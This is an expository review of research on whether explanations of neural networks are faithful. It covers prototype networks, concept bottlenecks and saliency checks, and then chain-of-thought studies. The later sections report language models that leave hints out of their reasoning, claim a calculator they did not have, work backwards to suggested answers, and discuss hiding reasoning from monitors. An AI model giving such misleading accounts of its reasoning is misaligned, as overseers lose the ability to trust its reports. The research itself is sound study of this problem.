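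Fel and colleagues trained networks with a "neural harmonizer", which adds a penalty when the pixels a network relies on differ from the regions people rely on. These networks matched people's maps better and also classified pictures more accurately, so the trade-off the researchers had found is not inevitable. But a map that resembles a person's is weaker evidence of a shared strategy if the researchers trained the network to produce it. Independent tests, such as anagrams or metamers, would show whether the likeness extends further.

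### What an explanation in human terms leaves out

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their experiment that if a network relies on patterns people cannot see, an explanation made up of things people can see must leave those patterns out. They warned that methods designed to make explanations look sensible to people can hide features the network uses. In their view, researchers cannot get explanations that are both faithful to the network and meaningful to people unless they also change how they train the network.

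Suppose a grebe's red eye and a faint pattern of pixels both raise a network's score for "western grebe". An explanation based on the red eye is then true but incomplete. The more the score falls when someone removes the pattern but leaves the eye unchanged, the more the explanation omits. For some networks the omission may matter little, since the experiments with altered pictures show that such patterns are sufficient for good accuracy, but don't show that every decision depends on them.

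Veerabadran and colleagues found that people are slightly sensitive to these patterns too, but the people in their experiments chose between two pictures, which does not require knowing what the difference is. A birdwatcher might feel that one photograph looks slightly more like a grebe than another and still be unable to name the pattern responsible, and an explanation in words needs a name for it. To explain the network faithfully, one would have to say that the red eye accounts for only part of the score, even if nobody could describe the rest.

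## Tests of explanation methods built to resemble human reasoning

Some researchers try to avoid such omissions by building the explanation into the network, so that it can reach a label only through steps a person can inspect. These steps often imitate human reasoning. The best-known example is ProtoPNet ("prototypical part network"), a bird classifier by Chen and colleagues. *OPAL* (2026), which proposes a new version of ProtoPNet, calls it and its successors the dominant approach among inherently interpretable models.

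### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

ProtoPNet starts like any other image network, with many layers that turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a seven-by-seven grid. Each position in the grid holds a vector, a list of at least 128 numbers that roughly describes one patch of the photograph.

The network compares these 49 vectors with its prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. It has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. A training step replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training photograph of the same species, so the program can display each prototype as part of a real photograph, such as the head of a particular woodpecker.

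To compare a patch with a prototype, the network subtracts one vector from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. This gives the squared distance *d*², which it converts into a similarity score:

*s* = log[(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*)]

The tiny constant *ε* prevents division by zero when the match is exact. The smaller the distance, the higher the score. Each prototype keeps only its best score among the 49 patches, and the network then adds up the weighted scores of all *m* prototypes for each species:

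*total* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ

At first, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. A later training step pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on ruling species out.

Chen and colleagues give the network a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matches a stored woodpecker head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matches a stored wing with a score of 4.392. If *ε* is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0015 and 0.0125. With weights of 1, the two matches would add 10.891 to the total for "red-bellied woodpecker". That species gets the highest total, so the network classifies the bird correctly.

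The explanation shows the matching parts side by side, in the form "this looks like that". It has an advantage over the grebe sentence of Hendricks and colleagues because the network uses these comparisons to classify the bird. Across the six underlying network designs tested, adding ProtoPNet's prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and in two cases raised it.

But the vectors being compared come from layers as opaque as those of any other image network. A score of 6.499 means that two vectors are close, without showing whether this is because of the colour of the head, its shape or something else.

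### What similarity means to the network

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that for people to understand these explanations, ProtoPNet would have to give two patches close vectors if, and only if, the patches look similar to a person. They tested both directions of this condition.

To test the first, they calculated tiny changes to the pixels, of at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, that would make a prototype match the wrong part of a bird. In one photograph, a prototype of a head came to match the bird's stomach better than its head, although a person would notice no change and the network still named the species correctly. They then tried to move the five strongest matches in each of 200 photographs, and moved at least one in 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93.0% for another.

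To test the other direction, the team used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail. They heavily compressed the photographs of 100 species and left those of the other 100 alone, as might happen by accident when training data come from several sources. One network trained on this mixture identified 80.2% of test photographs correctly when they had the same mixture, but only 44.8% when none were compressed. Similarity scores also fell sharply when the team removed the compression, although people can barely see the difference. The network had learned to use traces of compression to tell species apart, and its explanations did not show this.

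The JPEG experiment is the more worrying of the two. Hoffmann and colleagues were not surprised that their deliberate alterations worked, but compression is routine, and in this experiment the explanations were misleading on photographs that nobody had tampered with. They think such flaws are easy to spot in pictures of birds but more dangerous in medical scans, where doctors might hope to learn from the network which patterns matter.

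Their condition is strict, since even two birdwatchers may disagree about which birds look alike. An explanation could be faithful without meeting it if people knew what the network counts as similar, but ProtoPNet doesn't provide that information. If two patches are similar to a person and to the network for different reasons, the person would have to interpret the vectors, which nobody can do by reading them.

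Training on deliberately altered photographs reduced the success rate of the first attack from 99.5% to 34.0%, but also reduced the network's accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing training photographs at random worked better against the second problem. The network was right about 75% of the time on the mixed test photographs and 76% on uncompressed ones. Its similarity scores also became steadier, though the problem did not disappear.

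*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) presents a classifier that identifies birds by comparing them with prototype images of car parts, and it is still right 85% of the time.

### How people judge the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could use such explanations to judge a network's predictions. They compared four methods in 19 studies with 950 participants recruited online. Two of the methods were ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a classifier by Nauta, van Bree and Seifert that checks an image against one prototype after another. The other two produce heatmaps. Grad-CAM makes a post hoc map of the regions that mattered for a label, and BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions.

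In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species names to make participants rely on the explanations. The table gives the results for bird photographs, and its last column includes only cases in which the network was right.

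| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed ProtoPNet's wrong predictions less often than its right ones, so its explanations helped somewhat. But participants still believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The explanations could still have been faithful, because a faithful explanation of a mistake would show what misled the network, and that might look convincing too.

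The participants' similarity ratings are more relevant to the condition set by Hoffmann and colleagues. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship either, but this is weak evidence of a mismatch. The reported correlations and *p*-values imply that each calculation used only about ten data points, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected.

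*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people give unreliable answers when rating vague qualities on a fine scale, and that HIVE hid the scores ProtoPNet uses to weigh its matches. Kim and colleagues had simplified the display after pilot studies. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, scores and weights. Results from the simplified display may therefore understate what an expert could learn from the full explanation, though most people would probably struggle to use it.

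### Attempts to repair the explanations

Finding out which visual properties a match depends on can clarify it. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, altered the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of a photograph and measured how far the similarity score fell. The importance of a property is *g* − *ĝ*, where *g* is the original score and *ĝ* is the score after the change. For each prototype, they also averaged these differences over the training photographs, giving more weight to photographs that matched it well. The program adds these numbers to the picture, so a person can see, for example, that hue mattered more than shape.

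Some prototypes were misleading. One showed red webbed feet, which a person might take as a sign of a swimming bird, but the network responded mainly to the colour and also matched red feet without webbing. Another seemed to show a red eye, but hue mattered little, and the best matches from other species included black-eyed birds with dark and light stripes around the eye.

This method tests the network directly by changing the photograph and measuring the effect. Its main weakness is that the changes can overlap. For instance, smoothing away texture may also blur a shape. Nauta and colleagues did not test whether the added numbers help people.

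*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead shows several examples of each prototype. A prototype is a ball in the space of vectors, and every training patch inside the ball counts as an equally good match, so a person can look for what the patches have in common. One ProtoPNet prototype appeared to show the red throat of a male hummingbird. The new method's examples suggested that its prototype covered the grey head and the transition to the body more broadly.

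In a user study, participants saw explanations for a network's two highest-scoring species and chose the one they thought the network had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time when the explanations used multiple examples, compared with 51.5% for ProtoPNet. Guessing would give 50%. The improvement was statistically significant but modest, and the study used only ten photographs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that participants still had to work out what the patches had in common.

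Neither repair addresses the number of prototypes an explanation needs. In November 2025, Soria, Chihani and colleagues showed in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) that listing only the best matches can be misleading even if every prototype has a clear meaning. They imagine a network that uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins:

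| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, photo A | Score, photo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

In photo A, the totals are 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the network answers "royal". In photo B, the totals are 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so it answers "emperor". The best match in both photos is the royal's beak, with the same score. An explanation that lists only the best-matching prototype would therefore be the same for both photos, even though the network gives opposite answers.

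Soria and colleagues add prototypes to the explanation until it guarantees the answer. In photo A, one more prototype is enough. If the second-best match is the neck patch, with a score of 3, no remaining prototype can score higher than 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor's total is then 10 × 3 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 3 = 81, which is still below the royal's total of 5 × 3 + 10 × 8 = 95.

Guaranteed explanations for real networks contain many more prototypes. For a network trained on 200 bird species, they contained 239 on average, with 217 when the network was right and 352 when it was wrong, so an unusually long explanation could be a sign of an error. For a network trained on car models, they contained only about 12 when the network was right. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original explanations from the networks they tested were "misleading, or optimistic", but they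 concede that people could hardly use hundreds of prototypes.

That verdict depends on reading the ten displayed matches as sufficient for the answer. A display meant only to show the largest scores can be accurate but incomplete. The guarantee also covers combinations of scores that real photographs may never produce, which makes explanations longer. It applies only to the step from scores to species, so it would hold even if the prototype called "royal's beak" actually responded to traces of image compression.

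Showing ten prototypes can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) reports that prototypes tend to collapse onto the single most useful region of an image, so several apparent reasons are really the same one. Nauta and colleagues found 63 pairs of identical prototypes in their ProtoPNet. *OPAL* makes prototypes compete for each part of the image, which is meant to prevent this overlap. Other prototypes each mix several concepts, and *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) proposes splitting them up.

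### Concept bottlenecks

A network can also use named concepts instead of pictures. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. The first part of such a model scores each concept, such as "red eye", on a fixed list, and the second part calculates the species from those scores alone. A user who sees that the model has wrongly detected a red eye can correct that score and get a new answer, which shows directly how the answer depends on the score. Later versions generate the list automatically, so people don't have to label concepts in the training photographs.

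However, the scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model gives "red eye" a score of 0.91 when a red-eyed bird is on water and 0.89 when it is on land. Both scores seem to mean "yes", but the second part of the model can use the difference to detect water. The explanation would then attribute the background's effect on the prediction to the eye. Rounding both scores to 1 would remove this difference, but might make the model less accurate if the listed concepts are not enough to identify the species.

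Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that concept scores carry such extra information, and that the obvious remedies do not fully remove it. Kim and colleagues cite another analysis by Margeloiu and colleagues, in which the learned concepts did not match the real-world concepts they were named after. Correcting a score therefore tests only the second part of the model. To test the first part, researchers can change the bird's eye and its background separately and check which change affects the "red eye" score. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) proposes tying each concept to visible parts of images so that people can check what it stands for.

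### Attention weights and saliency maps

Some methods resemble human reasoning mainly in their vocabulary, as when researchers take attention weights to show what a network is "focusing on". For a text, the weights of all the words add up to 1. If *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the network's vectors for the words and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the weights, the network passes on

*c* = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ

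However, a large weight does not necessarily mean that a word mattered. Each vector may already contain information from neighbouring words, and if two words have nearly the same vector, shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes *c*.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested whether large attention weights mark the words that matter to a network's output, using networks that classified texts and answered questions. The weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when the word was removed. They also found very different sets of weights that gave almost the same output. They concluded that attention weights do not, in general, explain a prediction.

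Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that whether attention weights explain a network's output depends on what one means by an explanation. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one text at a time while leaving the rest of the network alone, although a network learns its weights together with everything else. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to give similar answers with different weights. They also tested whether a simpler network did better when given the original weights. On some tasks, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so the learned weights could explain little. On others, the original weights helped the simpler network more than the alternatives did, which suggests that they contained information about which words were useful.

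The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Even if other attention weights would give the same answer, the network may still have used its own. But Wiegreffe and Pinter did not show that attention weights are generally faithful either. Both papers studied small networks with one layer of attention. Current language models have many layers, each with several sets of weights, so a single set reveals even less about the whole computation.

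A saliency map that highlights a bird's head seems to show that the network relied on the head. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and produced the maps again. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

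Maps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so they passed these checks. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed much the same. They still showed the object's outline, much as an edge detector would. Because an outline looks like a sensible thing to highlight, people judging these maps by eye could easily prefer a method that reveals almost nothing about what the network has learned.

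Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a map of random noise would also pass, because it changes each time. Passing also doesn't make a method safe to rely on. Grad-CAM passed, but participants in HIVE believed 67.2% of the wrong predictions it explained.

### Designs that do better under test

Researchers have to test separately whether an explanation designed to resemble human reasoning is faithful. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test for the box that ProtoPNet draws around a matching part of an image. The feature vector used for the match can depend on pixels far outside the box. The researchers changed only pixels outside the box and measured whether the match became weaker or moved elsewhere. In one example, this reduced the similarity score by 75%.

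They then trained the networks to give similar matches when everything outside the best-matching region was hidden, and covered random parts of the training photographs. All four designs became less sensitive to changes outside the box, with ProtoPNet improving the most, and their accuracy fell less under these changes. Calculating the extra matches increased training time by about 40% on average. A box from a retrained network is therefore better evidence of where the network found its match, but it still doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered there.

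Other designs have also passed specific tests, such as the one in which Mercier and colleagues inserted prototypes into time series. But even if one network passes a test, another of the same type may still fail it.

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on networks like ProtoPNet and found no agreed way to measure the quality of their explanations, which makes designs difficult to compare. They conclude that the gap between similarity as people see it and as the networks compute it remains unresolved, and that these networks are not yet a competitive alternative to post hoc methods. The same network can also learn different prototypes from one training run to the next.

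Even so, prototypes can reveal mistakes that can't be seen from the label alone. Elhadri and colleagues describe a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. One of its prototypes for "benign" showed a coloured patch that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. A doctor who saw that prototype would have good reason to suspect the network was using the patch instead of the skin, and could test this by painting out the patch and running the network again.

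## What language models say about their reasoning and what they compute

A prototype network displays parts of its calculation, whereas a language model writes its explanation word by word, and nothing in that process guarantees that the words describe how it reached the answer. To find out whether they do, researchers need evidence about the calculation that doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

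### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, while it added 36 and 59. Their method breaks this activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something a person can often name, such as "a number ending in 9". It then produces a graph of how the features influence one another and the answer.

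The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum. Features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into a feature for sums near 92. The other path computed the last digit exactly. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths then combined to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

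The model also used the feature for 6 and 9 in text that contained no written sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it had to predict the year of publication, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to calculate.

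The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method children learn at school. The graph for the answer 95 in this conversation contained the same two paths as before.

The reply was partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final digit, 5, and like many people it had memorised the sums of one-digit numbers. But the reply described carrying and adding the tens, while the graph showed the model estimating the total. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the two differ because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them.

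Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. It might therefore have missed a carrying step, although the paths in the graph lead to 95 without one. The model had also answered in one word before anyone asked for an explanation, and it might have used the columns if it had written them out first.

Other models add by a method that looks even less like schoolwork. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm, which combines rotations. Suppose a full turn stands for 100. Then 36 is a rotation of 129.6 degrees and 59 is one of 212.4 degrees. Together they make 342 degrees, or 95 hundredths of a turn. A network can calculate the combined rotation from the sines and cosines of the two angles:

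cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. A second circle, on which a full turn stands for 10, would make the last digit clear because neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart. People do something similar when they work out that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, but they don't normally add 36 and 59 that way. The study conjectures that the models use the Clock algorithm for accuracy, much as people add with decimal digits instead of a slide rule. This similarity of purpose would not make "I carried the 1" a true description of how a model adds.

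Inspecting a model's computation sometimes reveals steps that a person would recognise. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances". Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented. Its written rationale also named preeclampsia, so it matched the researchers' findings on the main step. The researchers call the case simple and "textbook", and note that many other features were active.

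### Four conditions for faithful reasoning text

The medical example shows that reasoning text can be right about a step. Barez and colleagues, whose audit found many papers relying on such text, explain what would make a whole chain of thought faithful. In their example, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, adds the sides and answers 30 cm.

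Their first condition, causal relevance, is that each step makes a difference to the answer. A step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would still give 30. This happens when a model writes that the third side is 16 cm but then adds 13 instead. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) documents silent corrections of this kind.

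Causal dependence means that the answer results from the written reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model writes the same correct steps but answers 32. The geometry is then not the reason for the answer. Completeness requires the text to disclose every factor that was critical to the answer, but not every internal calculation. The text in this example is incomplete because it omits the false line.

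The last condition, soundness, requires the steps to meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law. Barez and colleagues say that faithfulness does not strictly require soundness, since a model can itself reason badly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary, which is not quite consistent. The first statement is more convincing, because if a model reaches its answer by a fallacy and writes the fallacy down, the text is faithful even though the reasoning is bad.

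Lindsey and colleagues compared what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about its reasoning with a graph of its computation, and found that the two matched on one problem but not on another. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was taking a square root, and the graph showed it calculating the root of 64. When another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot easily work out, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none and the graph contained no sign of a calculation.

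The researchers then told the model that a person had worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 next, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. When they suggested other answers, its reasoning ended at those answers. The model's value for the square root stayed at 0.8 whatever they suggested. The researchers chose these problems with a clear idea of what they would find, so the results don't show how often either kind of text occurs.

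Barez and colleagues count the explanation of 36 + 59 as a failure of completeness, a type of failure they describe as "lossy, not false". That seems too lenient. Leaving out the estimate made the explanation incomplete, but it also claimed that the model had carried a 1, which the graph does not support. The explanation also came after the model had answered 95, so its wording could not have affected that answer.

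### Experiments with hints

Understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours, so most tests of faithfulness use the text alone. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to another answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

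Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023. In one, they reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position for the next question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and according to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern. The models instead wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

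Those models did not have the extended training in reasoning that later ones received. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of the later models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put six types of hint into questions from two standard tests of knowledge and science. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time.

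*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the same six types of hint to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions with and without hints, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times in response to the five types of hint that were added text. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning text depended on the hint.

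| Content of the hint | Switched answers | Texts that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

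The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such as an answer key, more often than hints that appealed to authority, such as a professor's opinion, or to their own earlier answer.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in this study, nearly twice the rate that Yanda Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted more texts as acknowledgements. With a second procedure, which looked for key phrases and referred unclear cases to three other language models, Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.8% of the hints. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models with the first judge and top with the second procedure. A faithfulness score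 therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and judge were used.

Whether a hint helps or harms may also affect how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Young's hints were always wrong, so Young's study may overstate how often models acknowledge help.

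Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, the many people who read only a model's final answer usually wouldn't learn of the hint.

Most of what influences a model in use is also unlike an explicit hint in an exam question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a setting closer to that of an assistant that reads its user's files. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and appeared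 either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a file search. The researchers then counted how many of the answers that agreed with the user came with reasoning text that stated a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models stated such a decision less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material, and also when the evidence came through a tool rather than a user message. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. When the evidence came through a tool, every model also sided with the user without stating such a decision in a larger share of all its answers. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tools by at most 7 percentage points.

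Gema and colleagues counted only answers to questions on which the same model had taken no firm position without the evidence. Even so, some answers may have agreed with the user by coincidence, since each question had two sides and only 43% to 58% of answers matched the user's. In those cases, the evidence had no influence for the model to acknowledge. This makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, but it doesn't obviously explain why models gave fewer acknowledgements when the same words came through a tool.

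Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models ordinary questions and looked for contradictions, such as a model arguing for "yes" to both a question and its opposite. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### Omission and unfaithfulness

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests do not distinguish unfaithful text from incomplete text. Any readable account leaves out most of a network's computation, so a text that omits the hint may still describe other factors that influenced the answer.

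They first repeated the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the texts as unfaithful. When they then replaced the whole of an unfaithful text with three dots, the model's answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the experiments, and in 60% of cases in one experiment. They also made models unlearn single steps of the reasoning. For one model, at least half of the texts they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it. Many of the "unfaithful" texts therefore contained material that the models relied on.

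Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 texts for each question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. If *n* texts remained and *c* of them mentioned the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among *k* texts is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* texts from *n*. With a hint from a professor, this chance rose to nearly 90% for one model at *k* = 16, although it stayed below 50% for the other two. It hardly rose at all when the hint was an answer key in the question's data or a black square beside the answer.

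They take the rise as a sign that the texts were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its texts would also have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A person usually reads one text, which would omit the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions occurred at random, more attempts should make them more likely for every type of hint. However, if a model almost never mentions black squares, 16 attempts will still rarely produce a mention, so differences in how often the models mention each hint could produce the same results.

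Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let *p*(question, text) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading a question and a reasoning text. Then:

direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original text) − *p*(question, original text)

indirect effect = *p*(question, text written with hint) − *p*(question, original text)

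To measure the indirect effect, the researchers remove the hint from the question but keep the text the model wrote after seeing it. If the probability of the hinted answer rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the indirect effect is 0.20. With the professor's hint, the text alone had an effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even when it did not mention the hint. In a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, texts written in response to the answer key instead made the hinted answer less likely.

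The experiment shows that such texts often influence the model's answer rather than merely justify one it has already settled on. This supports what Barez and colleagues call causal dependence, but it doesn't show that the texts are complete. A doctor who reads four plausible arguments for a diagnosis still doesn't know that the model wrote them because a colleague's opinion was in the file.

Zaman and Srivastava accept that some texts are unfaithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem. They disagree largely about what people need the text for. A researcher looking for steps that influenced an answer can learn something from an incomplete text, but the text fails someone checking for an improper influence if it omits that influence.

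### Written steps as part of the computation

There is a good reason to expect reasoning text to matter on hard problems. A language model can do only a limited amount of work before it produces the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It then starts again with that token added to its input. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

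where *S*ₖ is the text so far, *M* is the model and ⊕ means adding the new token at the end. By writing down an intermediate result, the model can use it in later rounds and solve problems too long for any single round. The text is then part of the computation. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues argued on these grounds that a model has more difficulty hiding its reasoning from a monitor when it cannot do the task without writing the steps down.

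Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested how reasoning text influences answers by giving one model's reasoning to others. They used five models and 100 medical calculations, and removed any statement of the final answer from the reasoning before sharing it. Without shared reasoning, the models agreed on the answer 25% of the time. With it, they agreed as much as 66% of the time, sometimes on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B solved 43% of the problems with its own reasoning but only 24% with reasoning from the weakest model.

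So reasoning text can strongly influence a model. But GPT-OSS-20B solved 45% of the problems with no reasoning text, so it did not need the text for this task. Whether a model needs written steps depends on the model as well as the problem. A task that one model can do only by writing out the steps may be easy for a stronger model to do without them.

Levy and colleagues accept that the text contributes to the model's computation but deny that this makes it an explanation. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board, think and add one word. The board would hold what the person needs to continue. This might leave out most of the thinking and include private abbreviations, so a visitor could easily misread it.

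They give a mathematical example of both problems. The Catalan numbers, which appear in many counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each one from those before it:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

The program needs the earlier numbers to get 42, but a list of them doesn't reveal the rule. A different program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its notes would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and it would still calculate 42. Anyone who assumed those were the numbers it was using in the calculation would be wrong about every one. Similarly, "I need to reconsider this approach" might have a different function in a model's computation from the one a reader assumes.

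The example proves that a system can depend on text to produce an answer while using the words as a code for something else. It doesn't show that language models do this. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still give accurate answers, so a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produces its answer. However, Pal and colleagues found that models from several developers drew similar conclusions from the same text. This is easier to explain if the words keep much of their ordinary meaning, though models trained on similar data could also use words in similar ways that people don't notice.

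Levy and colleagues go too far when they state without qualification that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. When researchers inspected Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation on the square-root problem, it matched what the model wrote. The argument by Levy and colleagues does show that researchers need to make this check even when the model needed the text to reach the answer.

### Whether models can detect their own states

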